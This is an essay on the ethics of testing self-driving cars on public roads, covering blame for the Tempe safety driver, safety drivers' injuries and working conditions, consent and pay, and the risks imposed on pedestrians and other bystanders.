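How much blame a safety driver deserves depends far more on the kind of lapse than on its result. Drivers who react slightly late deserve none, and those whose minds wander after hours of uneventful driving deserve very little. If a driver looks away to do a task the employer requires, the employer is mostly responsible, at least when the glances are short. A driver who chooses to watch a programme deserves serious blame, and one who does so despite repeated alarms deserves even more.

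### The verdict on Vasquez

Vasquez was partly a moral crumple zone. She had limited control over what the car did, since other people had designed the software, disabled the backup brakes and decided that she should work alone. Blaming her also helped shield those people from criminal liability, and no one else was charged. Porter and colleagues take a similar view, that she was certainly negligent but that she alone carried criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures.

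It is less clear that she received more blame than she deserved. Blame isn't a fixed amount, so Uber's escape from prosecution doesn't show that her penalty was too heavy. If she was watching a programme, three years of probation for endangerment is not obviously excessive, because she repeatedly took a serious risk with other people's lives, against a rule she knew, and the offence does not imply that she caused the death. But the charge of negligent homicide, which she faced for nearly three years, did blame her too much, as did the many accounts of the crash that treated her glance at the console as the whole explanation. They held her responsible for Uber's decision to make one person's attention the last protection for anyone crossing the road.

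This conclusion depends on a fact no court settled. If Vasquez was reading messages Uber expected her to follow, she did much less wrong, and even the lesser conviction punished her largely for a conflict her employer had built into the job. She would then almost fully fit the description of a moral crumple zone. The streaming records and her first statement to investigators, that she had been using the tablet, make this version less likely but do not rule it out.

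## The risks that safety drivers bear

Rafaela Vasquez is known for failing to prevent a death, but safety drivers can also be harmed themselves. They spend their working days in cars that are still in development and may brake or swerve without warning. They also risk exhaustion, points on their driving licences and, after a serious crash, prosecution.

### Injuries from hard braking

In 2026 the news site TechCrunch reviewed 2024 and 2025 injury data for Waymo and Zoox from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo and Zoox Self-Driving Test Cars Cause Over 24 Injuries* (2026), 16 of the injuries were among Waymo's driving contractors and up to eight were at Zoox. These figures add up to at most 24, although the article puts the total at more than 24. Drivers suffered sprains, back pain and whiplash, mostly from sudden braking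 or steering while the cars were operating normally.

Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason. If all 16 injuries among Waymo's contractors were at Transdev, its yearly number more than doubled, from five to 11. But Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies entered new cities and drove more test miles, so the risk per hour in the car may not have increased. Some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots rather than on the street.

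People who press the brake themselves can brace for the jolt, but a safety driver may get no warning. Zoox's drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that the hard braking happened at almost any speed when the system detected something incorrectly.

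Uber had introduced its one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid false alarms like these. Software that brakes more readily protects pedestrians, but if it often mistakes harmless objects for hazards, the sudden stops can injure the safety driver and cause rear-end collisions. Better detection reduces the danger to both pedestrians and the safety driver. Until detection is good enough, a company's choice of how readily its cars brake also determines how the danger is divided between people outside the car and its own driver.

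Other motorists also put safety drivers at risk. Just before 1 a.m. on 13 May 2024, a car travelling at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone struck a Waymo test vehicle from behind on a Los Angeles freeway. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* reports that the test driver took control, stopped on the hard shoulder and went by ambulance to a medical facility with back pain. The California Highway Patrol described the injuries as mild to moderate, but Waymo's report to the federal regulator listed the highest injury severity as serious.

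OSHA's data probably understates the harm. American employers must record an injury if it needs more than first aid, keeps someone off work or restricts what they can do. They don't have to record a stiff neck if the driver takes a painkiller and finishes the shift. Only larger workplaces in certain industries have to send OSHA the details of each case, and all employers rely on workers to report their injuries. Without the number of hours drivers spent in the cars, the totals can't show whether the job is more dangerous than driving a taxi, but they do show that the cars injured people without crashing.

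### What drivers say about the work

The fullest account of the job from drivers themselves comes from China. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies between March and July 2022, for about an hour each. They averaged 6.8 years of professional driving experience, and many had driven taxis, trucks or cars for ride-hailing platforms. All but two were men, and nine had already left the job.

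Twenty-four of the 26 drivers said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it. Few thought their attention declined over time, and some said it improved. This seems to contradict the laboratory research on vigilance, possibly because the drivers worked on busy city streets, seldom drove for more than an hour at a time, and could be hurt if they missed something. But people are poor judges of their own lapses. The shuttle drivers in Linköping seldom rated themselves sleepy, yet they often failed to look where they needed to. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that their interviewees may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duties.

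The interviews are better evidence of strain, which drivers can report directly. One said the work was so mentally demanding that he was very tired by the end of the day. Another told the researchers, "Every morning when I go out for work, I pray to come home safely." An engineer had once told him remotely that a car was fixed when it wasn't, and as a result he nearly hit an obstacle during a test. The developers didn't have to ride in the cars during road tests. Engineers usually told drivers only roughly what had changed in new software versions, and didn't always know when the software might malfunction.

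Other people on the road could be hostile. Some motorists stopped in front of the test cars on purpose to see what would happen. One safety driver said that people inconvenienced by his company's cars took revenge on the next one they met.

The drivers' strongest complaints were about responsibility. Chinese traffic law at the time held the safety driver liable for violations even if the automated driving system had caused them. The company might pay the driver compensation, but it couldn't restore the points on the licence, and a bad record could keep the driver out of other driving jobs. Eight of the 26 said their companies might punish or dismiss them for an accident. At one company, an experienced driver who had trained a newcomer also had to answer for the newcomer's accidents. Two-thirds of the interviewees considered their company's system unfair.

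Drivers could still be blamed for a crash at companies that promised to hold the software responsible for its own mistakes. One driver explained that if you take over just before a crash, you may have helped cause it, and if you don't, you have failed to do your job. A safety driver's only job is to take over when needed, so a rule that makes this legally risky penalises drivers for trying to do it.

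The sample is small and comes from one country, where the law may have changed since. The researchers recruited participants through professional communities, social media and personal contacts, so drivers with grievances may have been more willing to take part. The interviews still show the kinds of harm drivers face, though not how common each is.

### The psychological harm of blame

Being blamed for a death can do lasting damage even to someone who is never convicted. Devitt (2022) discusses this danger for soldiers who work with AI systems that help select targets, and calls them "cooked apples", good people whose organisation has put them in a position where they can't act well. Devitt warns that they may become moral crumple zones, and that some may disengage from their work or suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something that violates their moral standards.

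The comparison with safety drivers is limited because a soldier who helps select a target intends to use force, while a safety driver intends to prevent harm. Devitt also argues that the effect could happen but does not count the people affected. Still, the same thing could happen in a test car, where a driver may feel responsible for a death because their hands were closest to the wheel, even if nobody could have reacted in time.

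Some of Chu's interviewees already felt this kind of responsibility. When asked whether they would let the car crash on its own to avoid liability, they said they would take over, and one said he would do so even if it could not prevent the accident. This is admirable in a safety driver, but people who feel this way are likely to keep blaming themselves after an investigation has cleared them.

Publicity can worsen the harm to a safety driver. After the Tempe crash, the public knew the driver's name and face within a week, and she waited more than five years for the criminal case to end. OSHA's data would seldom capture the psychological effects of such an experience, because the agency counts a mental illness as work-related only if the employee volunteers a health professional's opinion that it is.

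### Contractors and overstretched supervisors

Many safety drivers do not work for the company whose software they supervise. Transdev's drivers test Waymo's cars. If the software brakes too hard and injures a driver, Transdev has to record the injury and can offer rest, treatment or a different shift, but only Waymo can change the braking. Contractors may also do several jobs at once. The outsourcing company TaskUs describes field operators who take manual control, provide roadside support and help passengers.

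An injured safety driver who works for a contractor may be able to sue the developer when the developer's own staff could not. In most American states, workers' compensation pays for injuries regardless of fault, and in exchange employees generally can't sue their employer, though they can often sue another company that caused the injury. The contractor's driver generally loses this option if a court treats the developer as a second employer. The option is also little help to drivers who depend on getting further contracts.

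Direct employment does not guarantee good conditions either. Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston, Texas, sued the company after it fired him in May 2025. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* summarises his complaint. Medrano says that Tesla's limit was 15 safety drivers per manager, but that he alone was responsible for 38, who worked in three shifts around the clock. He says his duties included checking camera footage, investigating incidents and riding along with drivers every week, which would have taken 38 hours a week if he spent an hour with each.

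Tesla's alleged limit on the number of drivers per supervisor is close to Uber's ratio in Tempe, where supervisors still seldom checked the drivers' footage. A reasonable ratio does not ensure supervision, although assigning too many drivers to each supervisor can make supervision impossible.

At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, one of the Houston cars was in a collision. Medrano says he was so short of sleep that he took the driver's emergency call while asleep, gave unsafe advice and later couldn't remember the conversation. The driver stayed at the scene for about an hour. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* adds that an impaired stranger allegedly approached the driver there. Medrano says that when he complained about the workload, someone in human resources told him to set his phone to "Do Not Disturb".

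Press accounts disagree about who worked up to 80 hours a week. Electrek reports that the test drivers averaged 60 to 80 hours, while SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* says that Medrano worked up to 80. Kenney (2026), in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, also describes the drivers as overworked, but all three articles draw on the same complaint. If the drivers did work the hours Electrek reports, many exceeded the limit for American truck drivers, who may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight.

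These allegations come from one dismissed employee, who is representing himself and wants his job back. Tesla did not respond to Electrek's request for comment, and the first pre-trial conference was not due until 19 November 2026. Medrano's complaint about staffing has some support if it is true that, after firing him, Tesla promoted one of his subordinates to replace him and brought in two more team leaders.

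The most serious allegation about the drivers' own safety is that Tesla trained them to wait until the last possible moment to take over so that it could collect data, according to SlashGear's report on the complaint. The Next Web links the Houston drivers to Tesla's "Rodeo Team", whose members deliberately got cars into dangerous situations. In Chu's interviews, one driver said his employer wanted drivers to take over less readily so that it could see how the car reacted, which makes it more plausible that companies give such instructions. Other companies told their drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong.

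Engineers can learn more from a late takeover than from an early one, because they see more of what the car does. But a late takeover leaves the driver less time to prevent a crash. If a driver who was told to wait then reacts half a second too late, the recording will show the slow reaction but may not show the instruction.

### Whether taking the job amounts to consent

People often defend risky work by saying that the worker agreed to it. This defence works only if the worker understood roughly what the risk was and could have refused. It applies to some of the risks safety drivers take, but not to others.

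Safety drivers know that roads are dangerous and that the car may make mistakes. But they can't inspect the software, and most of Chu's interviewees said their companies didn't explain in detail how it worked. Some ignorance is unavoidable, because a company tests a car to discover failures it doesn't yet know about. Still, it is fair to expect the company to tell drivers what it does know.

A company may know much more than its public statements suggest. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* draws on interviews with one former Tesla engineer and nine former workers who had labelled video from the company's cars. They said the technology still struggled in recent months to avoid emergency vehicles and to stop for school buses with children getting on or off, while executives were promoting its safety. Reuters does not report what Tesla told its safety drivers,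 but a recruit who knew only the public claims would have had a poor idea of the job's dangers.

Disclosure also has limits. One of Chu's interviewees said that his company had warned him that the radar often missed low objects, but that he found it hard to act on the warning when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He fully understood the warning only after a fright. Consent given on the first day becomes outdated, because each software update can bring new faults.

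Like safety drivers, test pilots operate unfinished machines to find out what is wrong with them, and they accept much greater physical danger. But a professional test pilot usually has training in engineering, helps plan the flight and knows which part of the aircraft's performance it will test. The team normally starts with gentle manoeuvres and works up to harder ones, and the pilot can object to a step that seems premature. A safety driver may get only a rough summary of the latest update before testing it in unpredictable city traffic.

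Truck driving is closer to safety driving in pay and status. It is dangerous, but its hazards are familiar, and truckers control most of them through their own driving. American rules require truckers to be satisfied that their vehicle is in safe condition before they drive it, but safety drivers have no equivalent check for software faults.

Safety drivers' consent to the risk of prosecution is weaker still. Nobody who joined Uber's programme in 2017 had seen a safety driver charged over a death. Recruits today can read about Vasquez, but one American case isn't enough to estimate their own risk of being charged. They also can't know how much evidence about the company's decisions would reach a court.

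Even a fully informed driver can't agree to deserve blame for someone else's decision, although people can agree to take a risk or, as an insurer does, to pay for damage that someone else causes. If a manager cancels a safety check and a pedestrian dies as a result, having signed an employment contract doesn't make the driver guilty of cancelling it. Devitt argues that poorly informed people don't deserve blame unless they kept themselves ignorant. This would excuse a driver whose company hid a fault, but not one who ignored the road.

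Chu's interviewees had limited freedom to refuse, because they mostly relied on their driving skills and had few other ways to earn a living. Their agreement still has some value, since most people need a job and it would be condescending to say that only the well-off can consent to a risk. But a worker's acceptance is weaker evidence that the terms are fair when the worker has fewer alternatives.

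### Whether pay makes the risk fair

Economists since Adam Smith have argued that unpleasant or dangerous jobs have to pay more to attract workers. If safety drivers know the risks and take the job anyway, they presumably think it is worth it. One of Chu's interviewees said the pay wasn't very good but covered his needs, and that the insurance and housing fund made the job much better than driving for the ride-hailing company Didi. Ride-hailing drivers can also be injured in crashes, and closing the test programme to protect this driver might have sent him back to a job he considered worse.

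A small pay rise can also compensate for the physical risk. Suppose that each year one safety driver in 200 is injured and misses 150 working days. The average loss per driver is 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75 days, or 0.3 percent of a 250-day working year. A 0.3 percent rise would make up for the lost wages on average, though not for the pain, and workers' compensation would already replace part of those wages. Even if the real injury rate were several times higher, the rise needed would still be small.

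The calculation doesn't work for prosecution or a ruined driving record. Both are rare, but nobody knows how rare, and an employer can't serve probation on a driver's behalf. Paying every driver slightly more would also do little for the one who is prosecuted.

Critics can also point to how the gains are divided. If testing succeeds, the company has a car it can run without paying a driver, and the safety driver is no longer needed. Several of Chu's interviewees expected this. One hoped the technology would improve enough to make the job easier but not enough to end it. The job may also leave drivers with less to offer their next employer, especially if they drive for a living. An article from Bangor University about London's supervised robotaxis raises the possibility that people lose skill when their job changes from driving to watching a machine drive, but it does not measure this.

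A company could reply that its investors take a risk too. Safety drivers receive their wages even if the programme fails, while investors may lose everything they put in. This is a fair answer to the claim that drivers should share in the profits, but it is less convincing about injury and blame. Investors can reduce their risk by spreading their money over many companies, whereas a driver who is hurt bears the whole injury.

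The strongest objection to the present arrangement, regardless of profits, is that a deal can benefit both parties and still be unfair to one of them. Philosophers call this mutually advantageous exploitation. A safety driver may be better off with the job than without it and still have a legitimate complaint if the company could remove a serious risk at little cost and doesn't. Pay and choice can justify the dangers that remain after a company has taken reasonable care, including an occasional jolt from a car whose braking is still in development. They do much less to justify leaving 38 drivers with one exhausted manager, if Medrano's account is right, or telling drivers to delay a takeover without promising to take responsibility for the result.

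## Whether bystanders may be exposed to tests

Safety drivers have at least signed a contract, but pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists near a test car have not agreed to take part in the test, and they can avoid it only by staying off the road. Elaine Herzberg was one of these bystanders when Uber's car hit her in Tempe.

Companies usually defend their tests by pointing to the deaths that self-driving cars could prevent. Crashes involving human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, so a technology that prevented most of those deaths might justify some risk during testing. But the company decides to take that risk, and other people may be killed as a result.

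### The lives that testing might save

The best-known estimate comes from the American research organisation RAND, where Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, already 10 percent safer than the average human driver. They improve with experience, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

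The difference is 520,000 lives for a 20-year delay, or more than 2,000 a month. If road tests bring safe cars forward by even one month, a death during testing looks small in comparison.

However, the first scenario begins with cars that are already safer than people. Test cars in 2018 carried safety drivers because the cars were not known to be that safe. Kalra and Groves asked when to sell finished cars, so their result supports testing only if the tests allow those sales to begin sooner.

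Some testing on public roads probably does, but that doesn't justify every risk a company takes in the course of it. Uber's switch to one operator per car may have sped up its learning a little, but the crash then stopped its road tests for nine months. RAND quotes Kalra's own warning that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. Anyone who takes the future lives seriously therefore has a strong reason to test carefully. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and said that he had no influence on the work.)

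Weighing Herzberg against people who might be saved in 2050 may seem callous, and Hansson (2004) discusses why in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to save an equal number of unknown people through prevention, although the suffering seems to be the same. Hansson thinks this preference is hard to defend. The preference also has little bearing on the decision to test. Nobody knew before the crash who would die, so Uber was comparing one group of unknown people with another.

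The stronger objection is that the people put at risk are not the people who benefit. A patient who accepts a risky operation hopes to benefit from it, while a pedestrian killed by a test car cannot benefit from the safer cars that follow.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

Testing would be easier to defend if a company could first show that its cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show this.

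American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of a death in any one mile was 0.0000000109. A car with exactly that death rate would complete n miles without a death with probability (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ. If n is large enough to make this probability only 5 percent, a tester who sees no deaths in n miles can say with 95 percent confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than the human one:

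(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance.

Even that is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be involved in three deaths on average over 275 million miles, so it would fail the test 95 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, with the same 95 percent confidence, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years.

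The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it don't change, as pointed out by Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Developers update their software constantly, and each update weakens the evidence from earlier miles. Miles with a safety driver also provide weaker evidence about the car alone, because the driver prevents some of its crashes.

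A company can't prove its car is safe before exposing the public to it, because it has to drive the car among the public to collect the evidence. If the car were ten times as dangerous as a human driver, 275 million miles of testing would involve about 30 deaths.

In practice, nobody would let such a test finish, and less serious harm gives an earlier warning. Human drivers were involved in 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same method 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car injures people no more often. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers need simulation and other methods in addition to road tests, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. A company could therefore have given the people of Tempe good reasons to think the risk was small, but it could not honestly have promised that its test was as safe as ordinary traffic.

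### What current crash rates leave out

Driverless cars now have a good record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile and 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The reduction in crashes ranged from 35 percent in San Francisco to 76 percent in Phoenix, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed 4 percent more often.

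The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be involved in roughly half a death on average over that distance, so the comparison can't show whether the cars kill people less often. Later figures give stronger evidence on serious injuries. Waymo reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. Human drivers would have had about 11 serious injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as those drivers, the chance of no such crashes would be about 1 in 60,000. Waymo supplied both the count and the estimate for human drivers, but only a very large error could explain the gap.

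This evidence strengthens the argument from future lives, since it shows that years of testing can produce a car that injures fewer people. But we can learn little from it about the danger of the tests, because IIHS calculated its rates from cars that Waymo already trusted to drive alone. Of Waymo's 89 crashes that met the institute's standard, 25 happened under supervision, and the researchers left those out of the comparison.

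They also had to leave out every other company. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. The other companies had 70 crashes that met the same standard, but nobody can calculate a crash rate from them without the mileage. Waymo's present record is a poor measure of how safe early tests were, because it reflects a leading company's current performance.

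Crash rates also change as a system develops. Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Some of this fall is probably due to a 2025 change in reporting rules. Before then, companies had to log incidents as minor as a scraped undercarriage. But if much of the fall is real, people who met the cars in 2023 faced a considerably higher risk than people who meet them now.

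### Risk without consent

People who object to testing on principle can say that everyone has a right not to be put in danger without permission. Taken literally, this right would forbid almost everything, because driving to work or lighting a stove puts somebody else at some risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

*A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to keep the right without this result. The first is to hold that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, rights do seem to lose their force when the probability of harm is small enough, but nobody has found a credible way to set the limit. Test cars show why this is difficult. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still be involved in only one death in about 9 million miles, so the risk to any one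 pedestrian it passes is tiny, but the risk that a large fleet will kill somebody within a year is not. A threshold applied to each encounter would therefore permit almost any test, while one applied to a whole programme might forbid ordinary taxis.

The other way is to allow the risk but require compensation for the harm. Endörfer argues that when an activity is very beneficial and banning it would cause very large losses, a duty to compensate is likely to be an important part of any compromise. Compensation works well for a broken leg, but a pedestrian who is killed gets nothing, even though it was their right that was at stake. The money goes to the family instead, as it did when Uber settled with Herzberg's.

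A more promising answer keeps the right not to be put at risk but lets others override it when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Ordinary traffic more or less meets this condition, since the people it endangers also depend on it for food, work and ambulances.

Road tests may qualify too. In RAND's scenarios, introducing self-driving cars early saves an extra 520,000 lives in a country of about 330 million people, which gives the average American roughly a 1 in 600 chance of being one of them. If testing kills one person in a metropolitan area of 5 million, a resident's chance of being that person is 1 in 5 million, so even people who live beside the test route can expect to gain from testing. This comparison favors testing because it attributes the whole benefit to the tests and ignores injuries, and an 80-year-old would see little of the gain.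 But these corrections would have to be enormous to reverse the result.

On this view, testing in Herzberg's city was a good bet for her only if Uber took reasonable care. She could fairly have complained about the part of the risk that benefited nobody or that Uber could have removed cheaply, but not about the testing itself.

### The comparison with medical research

Medical researchers must normally obtain informed consent from the people they experiment on. Their research can also harm other people, such as the neighbours of a volunteer whom they have infected with a disease. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, points out that American rules don't require these people's consent or set a specific limit on the risk to them. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* adds that the federal regulations mention a duty to minimise risks to research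 subjects only, and that writers disagree about whether ethics boards should consider anyone else.

Even in medicine, then, bystanders have less formal protection than volunteers. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch finds this hard to reconcile with the moral equality of the two groups. But when researchers proposed to infect volunteers with the Zika virus, a commissioned expert report set a much stricter standard. It concluded that the risk to bystanders was reasonable only if it was close to zero, because they could not know about it, protect themselves or consent.

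Researchers can approach that standard by isolating volunteers while they are contagious, but *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that isolation burdens them significantly. Car companies make a similar tradeoff when they set the brakes to react to every possible hazard, which protects pedestrians but can injure the safety driver. But a company can't isolate a car from the traffic it is supposed to learn from. It can only lower the speed, choose quieter streets and add other safeguards.

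Steel rejects the idea that researchers need every bystander's consent, because a single refusal could then stop almost any study, even one that only made parking harder. Steel also observes that drivers put each pedestrian they pass at a tiny risk of death, and that pedestrians have no right to be asked first. In Steel's view, people instead have a right to decide together which risks to allow. In a democracy they exercise this right through the law, so researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission.

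If this is right, Uber had permission to test in Tempe. Arizona's elected governor had opened the state's roads to self-driving cars by executive order in 2015, and Uber needed no further permission. But this kind of permission is limited. The people of Arizona had agreed, at most, to let companies test self-driving cars, not to any particular plan for testing them, since the state didn't ask companies for one. Steel allows that consulting people directly can improve the quality of a community's permission, especially where ordinary politics works badly.

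It is also unclear which community should decide. Steel argues that it is artificial to give one group sole authority over research whose effects spread through a whole society. The benefits of self-driving cars would reach the whole country, so a single city should probably not have a veto. But a national majority could easily vote for those benefits while exposing only the people on a few streets to the danger.

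### Conditions for a responsible experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks, and gives self-driving vehicles as an example. He argues that whether people may be exposed to such a technology can't depend on each person's consent, because nobody could identify everyone affected, each of them would have a veto, and the information they would need often does not exist yet.

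He proposes 16 conditions in its place, derived from four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and treating people justly. Uber's test in Tempe met some of the conditions and clearly failed others.

| Condition | Uber's test in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Reasonable to expect social benefits | Yes |
| Risks contained as far as reasonably possible | No: Volvo's braking was off and drivers worked alone |
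| Data and risks monitored | Partly: Uber filmed its drivers but seldom watched the footage |
| Clear division of responsibilities | No: nobody with safety expertise managed road operations |
| Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Only in general terms |
| Subjects can withdraw | No |
| Harm reversed or, if that is impossible, compensated | Uber settled with the family |

The withdrawal condition is too strict for road tests if it applies to each person, because pedestrians cannot opt out of a test on a street they use. As a substitute, a city could confine tests to published routes and hours, so that a worried parent could at least choose another way to school. Residents could also have a way to get a test changed or stopped, which van de Poel makes a separate requirement.

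Most of the other conditions require ordinary care. A company could meet them without giving up road tests, and several of the changes Uber made after the crash brought it closer to meeting them.

### The learner driver

Almost everyone accepts learner drivers on public roads, so they are a good check on all these arguments. A teenager on a first lesson is more dangerous than an experienced driver, and nobody asks pedestrians for their consent. A principle that would forbid driving lessons is therefore too strict, which counts against any rule that everyone exposed must consent.

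The idea of a fair system explains much better why driving lessons are acceptable. Most adults were once learners or rely on people who were, and a society can't have experienced drivers unless it lets inexperienced ones practise. Kalra also compares self-driving cars to inexperienced drivers, asking whether the cars should be allowed on the road when they drive like teenagers or only when they drive as well as professionals.

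A test car with a safety driver resembles a learner with an instructor. In one respect, the case for allowing the test car on public roads is stronger, because engineers can copy an improvement to every car in the fleet, while each learner has to start from the beginning.

Most of the differences between learner drivers and test cars weaken the case for exposing bystanders to the tests. Insurers have decades of records on how learners crash, but a new automated driving system may fail in ways nobody has seen. A software fault also affects the whole fleet, rather than one car as a learner's bad habit does. And learners share the danger they create, while the engineers and managers who decide how a test car drives are usually not in the car.

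The most important difference is that a learner driver is easier to supervise than a test car. A learner makes mistakes every few minutes, which keeps the instructor alert. A test car may drive well for weeks, and people are poor at watching for failures that rare.

The comparison with learner drivers supports road testing in general, but it doesn't excuse how Uber ran its tests. Learners have to practice somewhere, but that wouldn't justify a driving school sending them onto 45 mph roads at night with instructors who sometimes looked at their phones and whom the school rarely checked.

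### Who carries the risk

In Tempe the safety driver was unhurt and the pedestrian died. A seat belt, airbags and a steel body protect the person in a test car, but not someone on foot. People who can't afford a car spend more time without that protection, as do children and people whose sight or hearing makes traffic hard to judge, like the visually impaired athlete whom Toyota's shuttle hit in Tokyo.

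Uber's test cars kept driving the same loop in Tempe, which concentrated the risk further. Someone who lived beside the loop and walked to work encountered far more test cars than someone a mile away. Van de Poel requires a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, with extra protection for vulnerable people. A company that keeps to one convenient loop has not tried to spread the risk, although a fixed route makes it easier to warn residents and learn the local hazards.

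Companies also choose which states to test in. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where it didn't need one. People in Arizona thus took on a risk partly because their state had looser rules. People in stricter states can also bear much of the risk. Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that California was "taking on a lot of that trial and error".

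Residents may get something in return for the risks of testing. Phoenix, whose metropolitan area includes Tempe, was the first city where Waymo offered driverless rides to the public, in 2020, and it has the best results of the four cities in the IIHS study. This benefits many of the people who lived with the early tests. But the benefit came from a different company, and Uber could not have counted on it to make up for the risks of its own tests.

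Local officials often have little say. Marni Von Wilpert, who chairs the public safety committee of San Diego's city council, said the city had not known when robotaxis were coming. In 2026 the council voted to ask California for authority over when and how companies deploy them there. Telling a city in advance places almost no burden on a company, though a city veto might block a technology that would benefit everyone.

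### Blaming the people outside the car

Bystanders can be blamed for a crash as well as hurt in it. The Tempe police chief's first account of the crash emphasized how Herzberg had crossed the road, and the NTSB later found that her "unsafe behavior" had violated Arizona law and was possibly due to drug use. The board listed this finding before any criticism of Uber.

The finding is accurate but incomplete. Herzberg crossed in front of an approaching car at night, and she would have lived if she had waited. But a company that tests carelessly endangers other people, whereas the danger of crossing carelessly falls mainly on the person crossing. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians wherever they are crossing, and Uber already knew that people crossed this way.

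The brickwork on the central reservation also encouraged the mistake because it looked like a path. The authorities altered the layout after the crash, which suggests they thought other pedestrians might do what Herzberg had done.

Herzberg died in the crash, so she could not give her own account. A pedestrian who sees headlights may reasonably expect the driver to slow down. Nobody knows whether Herzberg expected this, but if she did, her mistake was to assume that somebody in the car was watching the road.

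The pedestrian was a moral crumple zone in the police chief's first account of the crash. She had no control over the car, but the chief made her crossing the main explanation, which shielded both Uber and the driver. The board's later report did not shield them, because it listed her conduct as one of several contributing factors and criticised Uber at much greater length.

Other motorists can also be moral crumple zones, if Elish is right about the drivers who rear-ended Google's test cars. The cars' caution may have surprised those drivers. Driving depends on anticipating what others will do, so control over such a collision is shared, but the driver behind usually takes all the blame.

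The pattern continues. Of the 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County in 2026 when the Los Angeles Times reviewed them, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Some of these can't support Elish's suggestion, because a truck that hits a car waiting at a red light is at fault however the car drives. The suggestion fits better when the car has just braked for something that wasn't there, but the count doesn't separate the two kinds of crash.

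The IIHS study counted every crash involving a Waymo, whoever was at fault, so it offers a rough check. If the cars had provoked many serious rear-end collisions, these would have raised the total, which was still 68 percent below the human rate. Odd driving by Waymo's current cars therefore doesn't seem to cause much extra harm. Earlier test cars may have been worse, and in any single crash the motorist behind deserves to have someone check why the car stopped.

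### The safety driver as the reason for allowing the test

A company that tests unfinished self-driving software on public streets has to justify exposing pedestrians who have not consented to the risk. A large part of its justification is that a trained safety driver is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Uber relied on this more than most companies, since it had designed its car to leave the worst emergencies to the driver.

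The strength of that justification depends on how many mistakes the driver catches. Suppose a test car would cause a serious crash every 100,000 miles if nobody intervened. With a driver who catches 99 percent of its mistakes, it would cause one every 10 million miles. With a driver who catches 70 percent, close to the share of people who avoided the obstacle in the test-track experiments, it would cause one about every 333,000 miles. Bystanders would face 30 times the risk with the second driver, even though the software is the same.

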